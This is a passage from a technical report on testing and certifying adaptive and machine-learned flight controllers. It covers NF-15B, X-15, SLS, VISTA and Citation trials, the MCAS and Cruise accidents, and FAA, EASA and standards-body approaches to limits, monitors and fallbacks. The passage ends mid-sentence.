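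Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the unusual roll response mainly to one weight in the pitch network. In their calculations, a larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect, and the weight limit would have allowed it. But the roll errors during the oscillation stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent harmful learning, so the roll network's weight did not change.

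In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report a deeper flaw in the choice of inputs to the networks. One input was calculated from the same error that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction only, which effectively raised the controller's gain. Signals took about 50 to 60 milliseconds to pass between the networks and the flight computers. With that delay, a higher gain caused oscillations, which enlarged the errors and raised the gain further. The engineers had added the tight weight limits and large dead zones partly to contain this growth, and so to compensate for the bad choice of input.

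The redesign removed that input, shrank the dead zones, slowed learning during violent manoeuvres and made unused weights decay. It therefore loosened one limit and tightened others. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the first networks and 3 with the redesigned ones. In rolls from one bank angle to another, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees a second to 7. Burken and colleagues caution that they had too few ratings for a definitive comparison.

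The first networks did better at a different task, where learning clearly improved pitch control after engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards (the small wings near the nose) responded to the angle of attack. However, Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reported that the aircraft was more stable than the model had predicted, so the test was milder than planned. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs, so the flights never tested the limiter against the fault that had worried its designers most, a sudden full-deflection command from the networks.

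### One adjustable number for a rocket

The adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, has much less freedom. A conventional controller steers the rocket by swivelling its engines, and the adaptive part can only multiply that controller's command by a single number, k. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces some of the adaptive controller's concepts to the X-15, a rocket plane whose adaptive controller contributed to a fatal accident in 1967.

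In simplified form, the gain changes at the rate

dk/dt = a e² − b y − c (k − 1)

Here e is the difference between the rocket's motion and that of a reference model, y measures oscillation at the frequencies where the structure could vibrate or the control loop become unstable, and a, b and c are positive constants. The first term raises the gain k when the rocket follows its commands poorly, the second lowers it when oscillations build up, and the third returns it to 1, the value that leaves the conventional controller unchanged. The full law also fades out the first term near an upper bound and the second near a lower bound, so k stays within those bounds.

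Suppose c is 0.1 per second. A persistent error that makes a e² equal to 0.03 per second moves k to 1.3. If the error disappears, k falls to about 1.11 after ten seconds. A persistent oscillation that makes b y equal to 0.04 per second moves k to 0.6. In normal flight e and y are both small, so k stays close to 1 and the adaptive part has almost no effect.

The bounds on k can be based on the conventional controller's stability margins. If that controller would remain stable with its gain halved or doubled, the bounds can be 0.5 and 2, and no constant k between them will destabilise a rocket that behaves as modelled. But if the engines turn the rocket 1.5 times as strongly as the model predicts, k = 2 brings the total gain to three times the intended value. Stability then depends on the oscillation term lowering k in time.

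Multiplying the conventional command also limits what a fault in the adaptive part can do. The rocket's adaptive part can't command movement when the conventional command is zero, and it can't reverse the command's direction, whereas the networks on the NF-15B could add a command of their own. The drawback is that the rocket's design can't correct for a failure like the frozen stabilator, which made the NF-15B roll when the pilot wanted it to pitch.

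In 2013, before the controller flew on the Artemis missions, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 fighter whose computers made it pitch like the rocket during ascent. In simulated normal ascents, the gain k stayed close to 1. In other tests, engineers made the simulated rocket respond too weakly or too strongly, or made the sloshing of its fuel unstable. The gain rose when the conventional controller was too weak and fell when oscillations grew. The engineers also destabilised a real vibration of the F/A-18's fuselage, and the falling gain kept the vibration within bounds. Pilots flew some ascents by hand to check for harmful interactions between their steering and the adaptation.

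It made sense to test on an aircraft first because a mistake would not have destroyed a rocket, and the ordinary flight controls were available as a fallback. But the F/A-18 could reproduce only part of a rocket's ascent, and most of the dangers, other than the fuselage vibration, were simulated in software.

### A safety filter against a determined pilot

The VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues used it to test their barrier-function filter, which blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback controller. The fallback manoeuvre was a level turn of up to 180 degrees. The filter enforced an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a load range of 0.2 to 4 g, and a geofence, which is a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The altitude floor was far above the ground, so dropping below it would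 have done no harm.

The tests began with one limit at a time and then combined them, with 14 test points in five flights. The pilots tried to break the limits by pulling hard on the stick, pushing against the floor and ceiling, and rolling towards the geofence while flying alongside it. In one test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the geofence, floor and load limits for ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the altitude limits or the geofence.

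The aircraft exceeded the load limit several times, by a fraction of a g. The filter only clipped the command at 4 g, on the assumption that the aircraft would approach the commanded load without overshooting, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes, which is reasonable for a comfort limit but would not be for a load that could break the wing. They suggest clipping the command a little earlier or using a better model of the actuators.

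The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against the floor. If the pilot's command is −10 and the fallback's is +5, in arbitrary units, the blended command is zero when the fallback has a weight of two thirds, because ⅓ × (−10) + ⅔ × 5 = 0. If the pilot pushes twice as hard, the fallback needs a weight of 0.8, which the filter gives it only closer to the floor. The aircraft's resting height therefore depends on how hard the pilot pushes, and each change in the push can start another bounce. Giving the fallback more weight earlier would reduce the bouncing, but the engineers wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. Even so, the filter sometimes began to intervene far from the floor.

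During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter did nothing about it because nobody had given it a speed limit.

The filter is also meant to supervise machine-learning agents, but in these tests it supervised only a human. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Air Force had already flown such agents on the VISTA, in 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, the agents progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots on board could take over, but did not have to during the dogfights. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme. A dependable fallback is valuable when software changes this quickly during development, but because of those changes, the 21 flights are not a safety record for any one version.

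### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*) tested switching between controllers on two laboratory machines at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa. On both machines, the neural controller ran in one isolated part of a computer chip, and the monitor and fallback ran in another. The neural controller could therefore crash, run late or come under attack without directly affecting the monitor or fallback.

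One machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The team trained a small neural network to do this in simulation and used a simple linear controller as the fallback. The monitor used the angles and speeds to calculate an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region where the team had calculated that the fallback could still recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index dropped below 0.1. The wide gap between the two thresholds prevented chattering, which is rapid switching between the two controllers.

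In the published example, someone pushes the pendulum, the network drives it towards instability, and the monitor switches to the fallback, which steadies the pendulum before the network takes over again. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. This was important because the controller needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest in 10,000 measurements took 3.976 milliseconds to arrive.

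The monitor did not predict when the pendulum would leave the recoverable region, as the Simplex scheme requires, and switched to the fallback only after it had left. The team omitted the prediction because computing power was scarce and the calculated region was probably smaller than the true one. They report that this never caused a failure in their experiments. In simulations with the model's parameters changed by 5%, they also found no state at the edge of the region from which the fallback failed. Both results are reassuring for a pendulum, but a safety case would still need the missing prediction.

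The other machine was a small wheeled rover that had to drive down a 20-metre corridor with two turns. It was safe when stationary, so its fallback only had to slow or stop it. The monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distances ahead and to each side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

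The team tested this in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual and the monitor slowed it several times, but it finished the course.

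The simulated attack also revealed a weakness in the design. In a corridor only two metres wide, large safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops, so the team made them smaller. They considered this acceptable because the network normally couldn't command more than 1 m/s, but the attack raised that limit to 2 m/s. The rover still got through, but its side zones had been sized for the lower speed. If a monitor's margin relies on a limit inside the untrusted controller, either the monitor has to enforce that limit or the limit has to be treated in the safety case as part of the safety system.

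### From frozen to continuous learning

The other tests started with a controller that engineers had largely designed or trained beforehand. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that began each trial with no model of the aircraft. The team flew it on a Cessna Citation II, a small jet used for research by Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. It controlled only one axis at a time, and its task was to make the aircraft pitch or roll at a commanded rate.

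The controller had its first clear success in November 2022, in a trial where it stopped learning before the test itself. For the first 20 seconds, it moved the elevator in a fixed pattern and estimated the aircraft's response. It then followed practice commands for 40 seconds, updating its policy in the last five seconds, and flew the 40-second test with its parameters fixed. The team later let the controller keep learning throughout the trial after the same 20-second start, and this first succeeded in August 2023.

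| Campaign | Trials | Trials that did not meet the specifications |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 |

In two of the November failures, the controller estimated some of the aircraft's responses with the wrong sign, and in one of these its commands were reversed. Freezing the parameters would have preserved these errors. A frozen controller is a conservative choice only if someone tests the frozen version before relying on it.

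From the first success with continuous learning onwards, 24 of 26 trials met the specifications. The controller failed both times the crew extended the wing flaps from 15 to 40 degrees during a trial. It had already passed with the flaps set before the trial to 15 degrees and to 40 degrees, though with slight oscillations at 40. It had also passed when the crew extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them while it was learning. The two failures are particularly relevant to widening the limits because success at each setting separately did not guarantee success when the aircraft moved between them.

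Before these flights, a search program varied the simulated aircraft's weight distribution, damping and response to its controls within set limits, such as 10%, until it found the combination that made the controller perform worst. The team then retuned the controller for that case. They had also planned to run the controller on its real hardware with a simulated aircraft, but skipped that step because the simulation was not available in a suitable form.

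Konatala and colleagues set 15 requirements and left four untested: coping with wind and turbulence, the speed and precision of the response, handling qualities for pilots, and tolerance of an engine failure. Omitting engine failure matters most because the project aimed to prevent loss of control after unexpected faults. Moving the flaps or landing gear also changes how an aircraft flies, but the crew expects the change and can reverse it.

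### Chosen dangers and small numbers

All these tests were supervised under favourable conditions. Test pilots flew the aircraft, engineers watched the data in real time or designed the course, and everyone knew roughly what would happen. On the NF-15B, pilots needed clearance from the control room each time they selected a test mode, and they had three ways to disengage the system. An airline crew surprised by a fault at night would have far less help, so the tests provide little evidence of how well ordinary users would supervise such a system.

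The samples are also small. If the VISTA's 14 test points were a random sample of dangerous situations, no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the filter fails in fewer than about one in five such situations. But the sample was not random, because the engineers chose dangers they had designed the filter to handle. More flights of the same kind would make the team more confident about those dangers but would not show how often others occur.

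Tests that deliberately trigger the fallback also can't show how often it would intervene needlessly in service. Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms on the rover, but each run covered about 20 metres, so they would almost certainly have missed a false alarm that occurred once a day.

Small tests can expose errors that are common or built into the design. The NF-15B's oscillations appeared in two of pilot B's three formation flights with the first networks, and the Citation's trouble with moving flaps appeared at the first attempt. Engineers did not need statistics to see that those designs were not ready for wider limits. The restricted conditions and available fallbacks let them learn this without losing an aircraft.

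## What accidents show about authority, limits and fallbacks

In the flight tests, faults appeared at a safe height with engineers watching, but in three other cases they appeared in operation, and people died or were badly hurt. Of those three systems, only the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains while flying a NASA rocket plane, was a learning controller. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, was ordinary software with fixed rules. The Cruise robotaxi used machine learning to perceive the road, but the harm came from how it responded after a collision. The last two cases are still relevant because engineers can set a limit badly or choose the wrong fallback whether or not the system learns.

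### How the X-15 set its own gains

The X-15 flew to the edge of space and back between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft carried the MH-96 adaptive controller. Air density varied enormously along the flight path, and a gain that suited thin air would be far too high lower down. If the control surfaces become ten times as effective, the gain has to fall to about a tenth.

Instead of looking up the gain from measurements of speed and air pressure, the MH-96 found it by trial, separately for pitch, roll and yaw. It raised the gain until the control loop just began to oscillate, at what engineers called the critical gain, and then kept the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

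y = |filtered command| − k

The filter passes only the frequencies at which the loop would oscillate, and k is the largest acceptable amplitude. A positive y lowers the gain and a negative y raises it.

The method worked well without needing accurate aerodynamic data in advance. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) rates the adaptive aircraft above the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, mainly because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry.

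Each gain depended on one signal, which other things could disturb. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes errors that set the gain too low and errors that set it too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain some of the same frequencies as a real oscillation, so they drove the gain down. This usually did no harm, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum gain.

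Too high a gain was more dangerous. A large, slow command could push the electronics to their limit, and a signal stuck at its limit lacks the small oscillation that the filter detects. The gain then climbed past the critical value, and the oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their actuators' maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. Engineers knew about this problem. On two flights, the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used up all the movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll.

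### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft on its 65th flight. A pod on the right wingtip carried a measuring probe with a commercial electric motor. According to NASA, the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and its designers assumed that it would be fine everywhere. In thin air, the motor's high-voltage parts arced and sent electrical noise into the aircraft's systems. The accident therefore began with a part that nobody considered critical to flight, whose operating domain was widened without examination.

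Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the sequence to the second:

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Arcing begins at about 90,000 feet |
| 1 min 27 s | Adams switches the attitude instrument to its precision mode |
| 2 min 44 s | The aircraft passes its peak, at about 261,000 feet |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
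| 3 min 46 s | The electrical noise stops |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The spin ends in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

Near the top of the flight, the tail surfaces had almost no air to work against, so small rocket thrusters had to steer the aircraft. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. This normally worked, because the gain was high only when the air was thin. But the noise held the gains down, so the thrusters stayed off for nearly the whole unpowered arc, and Adams had no warning that they were off.

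The main attitude instrument made matters worse because it had two modes and didn't show which one was active. Once Adams was steering with the left-hand stick, his inputs made sense for the normal mode, but the instrument was in the precision mode. He turned the aircraft further from its heading until it was flying sideways at 240,000 feet and entered a spin. The telemetry had turned erratic one minute after launch, but the flight controller kept assuring Adams that all was well. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction.

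A monitor then failed in a way its designers had not considered. It treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees a second as a gyroscope fault. That threshold may have been sensible for ordinary flight, but about ten seconds into the spin it caused the monitor to disconnect a working gyroscope, and with it the yaw damping the aircraft needed at that moment.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then, the large commands and fast rotation had masked the oscillation signal and driven all the gains to their maximum. The pitch gain should have dropped quickly as the air thickened, but it stayed high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees, taking about 0.8 seconds each way, which left Adams no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

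### Would a better adaptive controller have saved it?

Dydek and colleagues set out to answer this by simulation. Their replacement adds an adaptive correction to a conventional controller, whose gains they calculated at ten points along the planned flight path. The adaptive parameters have an upper bound, and the learning rule ignores the part of the error caused only by a control surface reaching the end of its travel. They proved that this design is stable under stated assumptions, which nobody had done for the MH-96.

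To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the right tail surface's effect by 80% at 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated MH-96 lost control. The new design completed the manoeuvre almost as accurately as in a normal flight, though its control surfaces were often at or near their limits. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers.

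That conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation shows. In NASA's reconstruction, the noise lowered the gains and kept the thrusters off. It also disconnected the pitch and roll actuators once, for about five seconds, but it did not disable one tail surface for the rest of the flight. The noise had stopped before Adams reported the spin. The simulated aircraft has no thrusters, and no pilot to misread an instrument. The model's listed limits cover how far the surfaces can move but not how fast, and the limit on speed sustained the final oscillation in the real aircraft. The simulation is good evidence that the new design tolerates a severe, lopsided failure that defeats the old one, but whether the new design would have survived flight 3-65 is still unknown.

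*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), a later NASA study, examines how electrical, flight control and instrument failures combined and how they affected the pilot's decisions. The NASA team explained the final oscillation using describing functions, an early twentieth-century method for predicting when a nonlinear loop will oscillate. Orr warned that designers who rely only on simulation might have missed this case.

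Adaptation seems partly to blame for the accident. Thompson and Welsh thought that several changes unrelated to it, including faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. But they added that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such design compromises. Adaptation contributed twice, first when the noisy gains kept the thrusters off and again when the pitch gain stuck at its maximum. A controller with fixed gains and hand-operated thrusters would have avoided both problems, though Adams could still have misread the display.

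The MH-96 had an upper bound on its gain, but the bound was the same at every altitude. The maximum gain was harmless in thin air but made the aircraft unstable at lower altitudes. A limit on a learning controller must either be safe throughout the operating domain or vary with the conditions. Varying it requires the measurements that the MH-96 was designed to do without. The accident is strong evidence against loose bounds and against using an adapted parameter to control something else. It is much weaker evidence against designs like the Space Launch System's, whose narrow bounds can be based on known stability margins.

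Thompson and Welsh also questioned whether the aircraft had needed adaptation. The X-15s with fixed gains had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, and pilots rated them about the same as the adaptive version in most phases of flight.

### MCAS: more authority on an old assessment

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turns the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people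 on the two aircraft. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated a very high angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The first version of MCAS had tight limits. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that it relied on several sensors, including accelerometers, and could move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees in ten seconds. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise it to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The revision increased the system's authority about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees, and extended its operating domain to lower speeds. It also removed a cross-check, because one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to trigger the system.

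Boeing did reassess part of this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, says that pilots repeated the hazard assessment in a motion simulator after the change. Boeing kept the failure class at "major", the second lowest of the four. The NTSB says these tests included an unwanted activation to MCAS's maximum authority, but Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, say the simulations never included the stabiliser reaching the full 2.5 degrees.

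Both agree that the tests left out the other effects a failed sensor would have in the cockpit. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly to see how pilots would respond to the movement itself. On the real flights, the same faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the cause with all these warnings active.

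The class determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. For a "major" failure, the rules didn't require a fault tree or a systematic search for single failures with serious effects. According to the KNKT, such a search could have identified reliance on a single sensor as a weakness, and a more severe class should have ruled it out.

### A limit on each push

Boeing also assumed in its assessment that the crew would act as the fallback. Pilots were expected to respond correctly within three seconds, hold the nose up with the control column, and then use the trim switches to return the stabiliser to its proper position. But the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switches if the sensor still showed a high angle. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. A limit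 on each step limits the total only if something reliably reverses the earlier steps, and here that depended on the pilots.

Under the original limit, four uncorrected activations would have moved the stabiliser less than a single one did under the new limit, so the crews would have had much more time. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but it did not while MCAS was operating, so the crews also lacked a familiar defence. In the last phase of the Lion Air flight, the pilots would have needed more than 100 pounds of force on the column, against a regulatory limit of 75.

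Another fallback was a pair of switches that cut power to the trim motor. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, eventually used these switches, and reached their destination by trimming with a hand wheel. But they left important details out of their written report, and the airline did not investigate before the next flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, when the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The switches stop the stabiliser but don't return it to its correct position, so the pilots still had to pull hard to stay level. According to the flight data, the power was apparently back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The switches could save an aircraft in some states, but perhaps not in the state this one had reached.

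The FAA as a whole did not examine the wider limits. An FAA spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, said the change did not trigger an additional safety assessment because it did not affect flight at higher cruise speeds, which the agency considered most critical. That reasoning accounts for how strongly one stabiliser movement affects the aircraft, but not for repeated movements or a confused crew. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change. Courthouse News reports that FAA flight test staff knew about it, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Inspector General they did not.

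MCAS could not learn, but a learned correction with a growing limit could easily fail in the same way. MCAS's first limit was cautious, but engineers later loosened it for a good reason, checked the new version against old assumptions, and did not record the updated analysis where the specialists reviewing the system would see it. A conservative first configuration offers little protection if its approval carries over to later versions. Each increase in authority should at least require a new review of the failure classification and tests in which the sensors fail as they would in service. The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, which restores some of the protection that the 2016 revision removed.

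### When pulling over was the wrong response

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Moments later it tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact of that kind, but stay where it was after a frontal impact. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of the side cameras.

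Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after many minor collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, and this car had no reliable way to check. The car appears to have carried out the manoeuvre much as its designers intended, but starting it in that situation was a mistake.

The better default depends on how much harm each error would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi left standing in a city lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury before help arrives. Moving it is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped underneath is lower than that. After a collision that may have involved a person, the car's software can hardly establish that the chance is that low, so the car should stay still until someone has looked. On a railway crossing, the same calculation could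 favour moving. A fail-safe response therefore needs its own monitor to check that the response was designed for the situation, and a separate default for when that check is inconclusive.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A pilot service of a few million miles would probably never have revealed such a fault. Engineers could have found it with less effort by listing the states in which the car might start to pull over and asking what would happen in each.

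### One accident in 199 flights

Each investigation established how a system can fail, but not how often it happens. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96. If the one fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, there would still have been about a one in three chance of it happening on a flight with the MH-96. The accident count is therefore almost no evidence that adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed gains, and the case against the MH-96 has to rest on the failure mechanism that investigators reconstructed.

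Accident reports are also a skewed sample. Investigators reconstruct crashes in great detail, but many flights with the same fault land safely and leave little record. The Lion Air flight the day before the accident would probably have left little record too if the aircraft had not crashed the next morning.

It is even harder to say what a different order of approval would have prevented. NASA flew the MH-96 for nearly six years before the accident without removing the danger. More flights at moderate altitude might have revealed nothing further, since the probe's motor arced only in thin air. For MCAS, a simulator test with a failed sensor and the full 2.5 degrees might have led Boeing to choose a more severe class. But test pilots who expected the fault might have handled it well, leaving the class unchanged.

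In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the 737 MAX as an example of how badly wrong a carefully reviewed safety claim can be. They suggest that companies and regulators study how often such claims have failed, and by how much. Such a study would have to count the approvals that held up as well as those that ended in an accident.

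## What regulators accept first, and how they allow later change

Nobody could run such a study on learned controllers yet, because regulators have approved too few of them in critical roles. Officials have had to judge what to allow first. Their rules are useful evidence of what experienced people, who would share the blame for an accident, are willing to approve, but officials can be wrong, as the FAA was about MCAS.

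Most of the rules start with frozen parameters and with functions whose failure would do limited harm. They differ more on what a manufacturer may change afterwards.

### The FAA takes learned systems one project at a time

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned controllers. Those regulations require a system to perform its intended function and to keep the risk from failures acceptable, but they do not prescribe how it is built. The agency does not yet have an agreed way for an applicant to show that a trained network meets these requirements. Until it does, the FAA and each applicant settle the criteria for each project in documents called issue papers. The agency plans to turn the lessons from several projects into general policy, starting with uses where a failure would have little effect.

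The FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It gave no such date for controllers that keep learning after approval, which it called a lower priority, and it expected work on them to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. The agency is concerned that such a controller may adapt and become less safe than the approved version. New regulations might have to require constant monitoring of the controller's performance or repeated certification.

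This ranking partly reflects demand. Designers have mostly asked the FAA about complex algorithms and image processing, and an agency still building its AI expertise has good reason to deal with those first. The lack of an approval route for learning controllers is therefore weak evidence that they can't be made safe, though it is a much stronger reason for a manufacturer who wants approval soon to freeze the parameters.

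The FAA has not accepted runtime assurance as a general solution. It lists the approach as a research topic and asks why the backup controller isn't the primary one if it can guarantee safe performance. Usually the answer is that the backup is safe but can't do the job, as with a car controller that can only brake. If the backup does the job almost as well, the applicant may be unable to justify using the learned controller. The FAA also asks the harder question of how confident anyone can be in the guarantee.

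### EASA's limits have begun to move

EASA uses concept papers to tell applicants what to expect before binding rules exist. The second issue, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It excludes the highest assurance levels, which are A and B for aircraft software. EASA wrote that this limit would be "revisited when experience with AI/ML techniques has been gained". This is the argument for a conservative first configuration, although EASA did not specify how much experience would be enough, or with which functions.

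EASA is now drafting formal rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much it leaves for people to do. Level 0 analyses information in the background, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and sets general standards for levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to individual fields of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

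According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone-training website 120magl, the first proposal excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, EASA would now allow systems at level B, the level for hazardous failures, which its 2024 guidance also excluded. Few learned components can have built up much service experience in the 20 months between the two documents, so the change is probably due more to better test methods, which EASA has been funding research on, than to flight experience.

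In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and level 3, and took comments until 12 August. Reinforcement learning is a training method, and a policy that engineers train this way in a simulator and then freeze is like any other learned controller. Accepting the method therefore does not mean accepting a controller that continues to train in flight.

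Level 3 includes operations where the responsible person is remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for such operations. A remote person may step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system may monitor it. The independent system resembles the monitor in a Simplex design and would need the same scrutiny.

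The essay also describes a credit for "net safety benefit", which bears on how limits could widen. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one. It would not lower the level for catastrophic failures or below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. The credit could reduce the harm done by refusing systems that prevent accidents. But the estimate of the benefit would often come from the same simulations and models whose reliability is in doubt. An applicant who overestimated the system's benefit would then face a lower standard of evidence because of that mistake.

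The other idea is shadow operation, in which the learned system runs during real flights without controlling anything. Engineers could see how often the learned and conventional controllers disagree in ordinary weather with ordinary crews. They would learn much less about how the aircraft responds to the learned controller's commands, because the aircraft follows only the conventional controller, and after a few seconds the two would have flown it along different paths. Shadow operation is therefore a good way to find surprising commands before the first approval, but the data it produces would be poor justification for giving the learned system more authority.

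### A standard that stops at level C

Both agencies are counting on an unfinished industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, have been working on it since 2019, with contributions from regulators.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the limits of the standard's first issue. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that do not adapt in service. Developers first assess how severe a failure could be, and they can't use the standard if that severity requires anything above level C. The committee ruled out online learning to limit risk. In the committee's view, a deployed model is software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which excludes a model that keeps changing after it is qualified.

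A ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but publication has slipped to the end of that year. EUROCAE plans a separate study, scheduled for mid-2027, of what reinforcement learning would require. The rules for reinforcement learning would come in a second issue.

Level C covers some functions a learned controller could perform on an aircraft, but excludes any whose failure could kill someone. Engineers who want to use learning in primary flight control would have to argue, as in the ASTM approach, that separately assured monitors and fallbacks contain the learned controller. Alternatively, if EASA adopts the net safety benefit, a level B function could on paper drop to level C and fall within the standard's scope. It is unclear whether the standards body would accept that use.

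The FAA, EASA and the standards committee have all put frozen systems first, but their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three because their work is connected. The FAA takes part in the committee and is trying to harmonise its methods with other authorities, and EASA follows the committee's work to fill out its own guidance.

### Machines that rewrite their own rules

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, covers factory equipment and grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows at most one in 100 million. The 2010 edition rates artificial intelligence for fault correction and software that reconfigures itself while running as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. It makes no recommendation for or against either technique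 at SIL 1.

That entry applies only to programs that diagnose and correct faults in a running system, and it does not ban neural networks even there. Developers may use a technique that is not recommended if they document the reasons and the assessor agrees, though few would want to begin an assessment by defending one.

ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, published a fuller treatment in 2024, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

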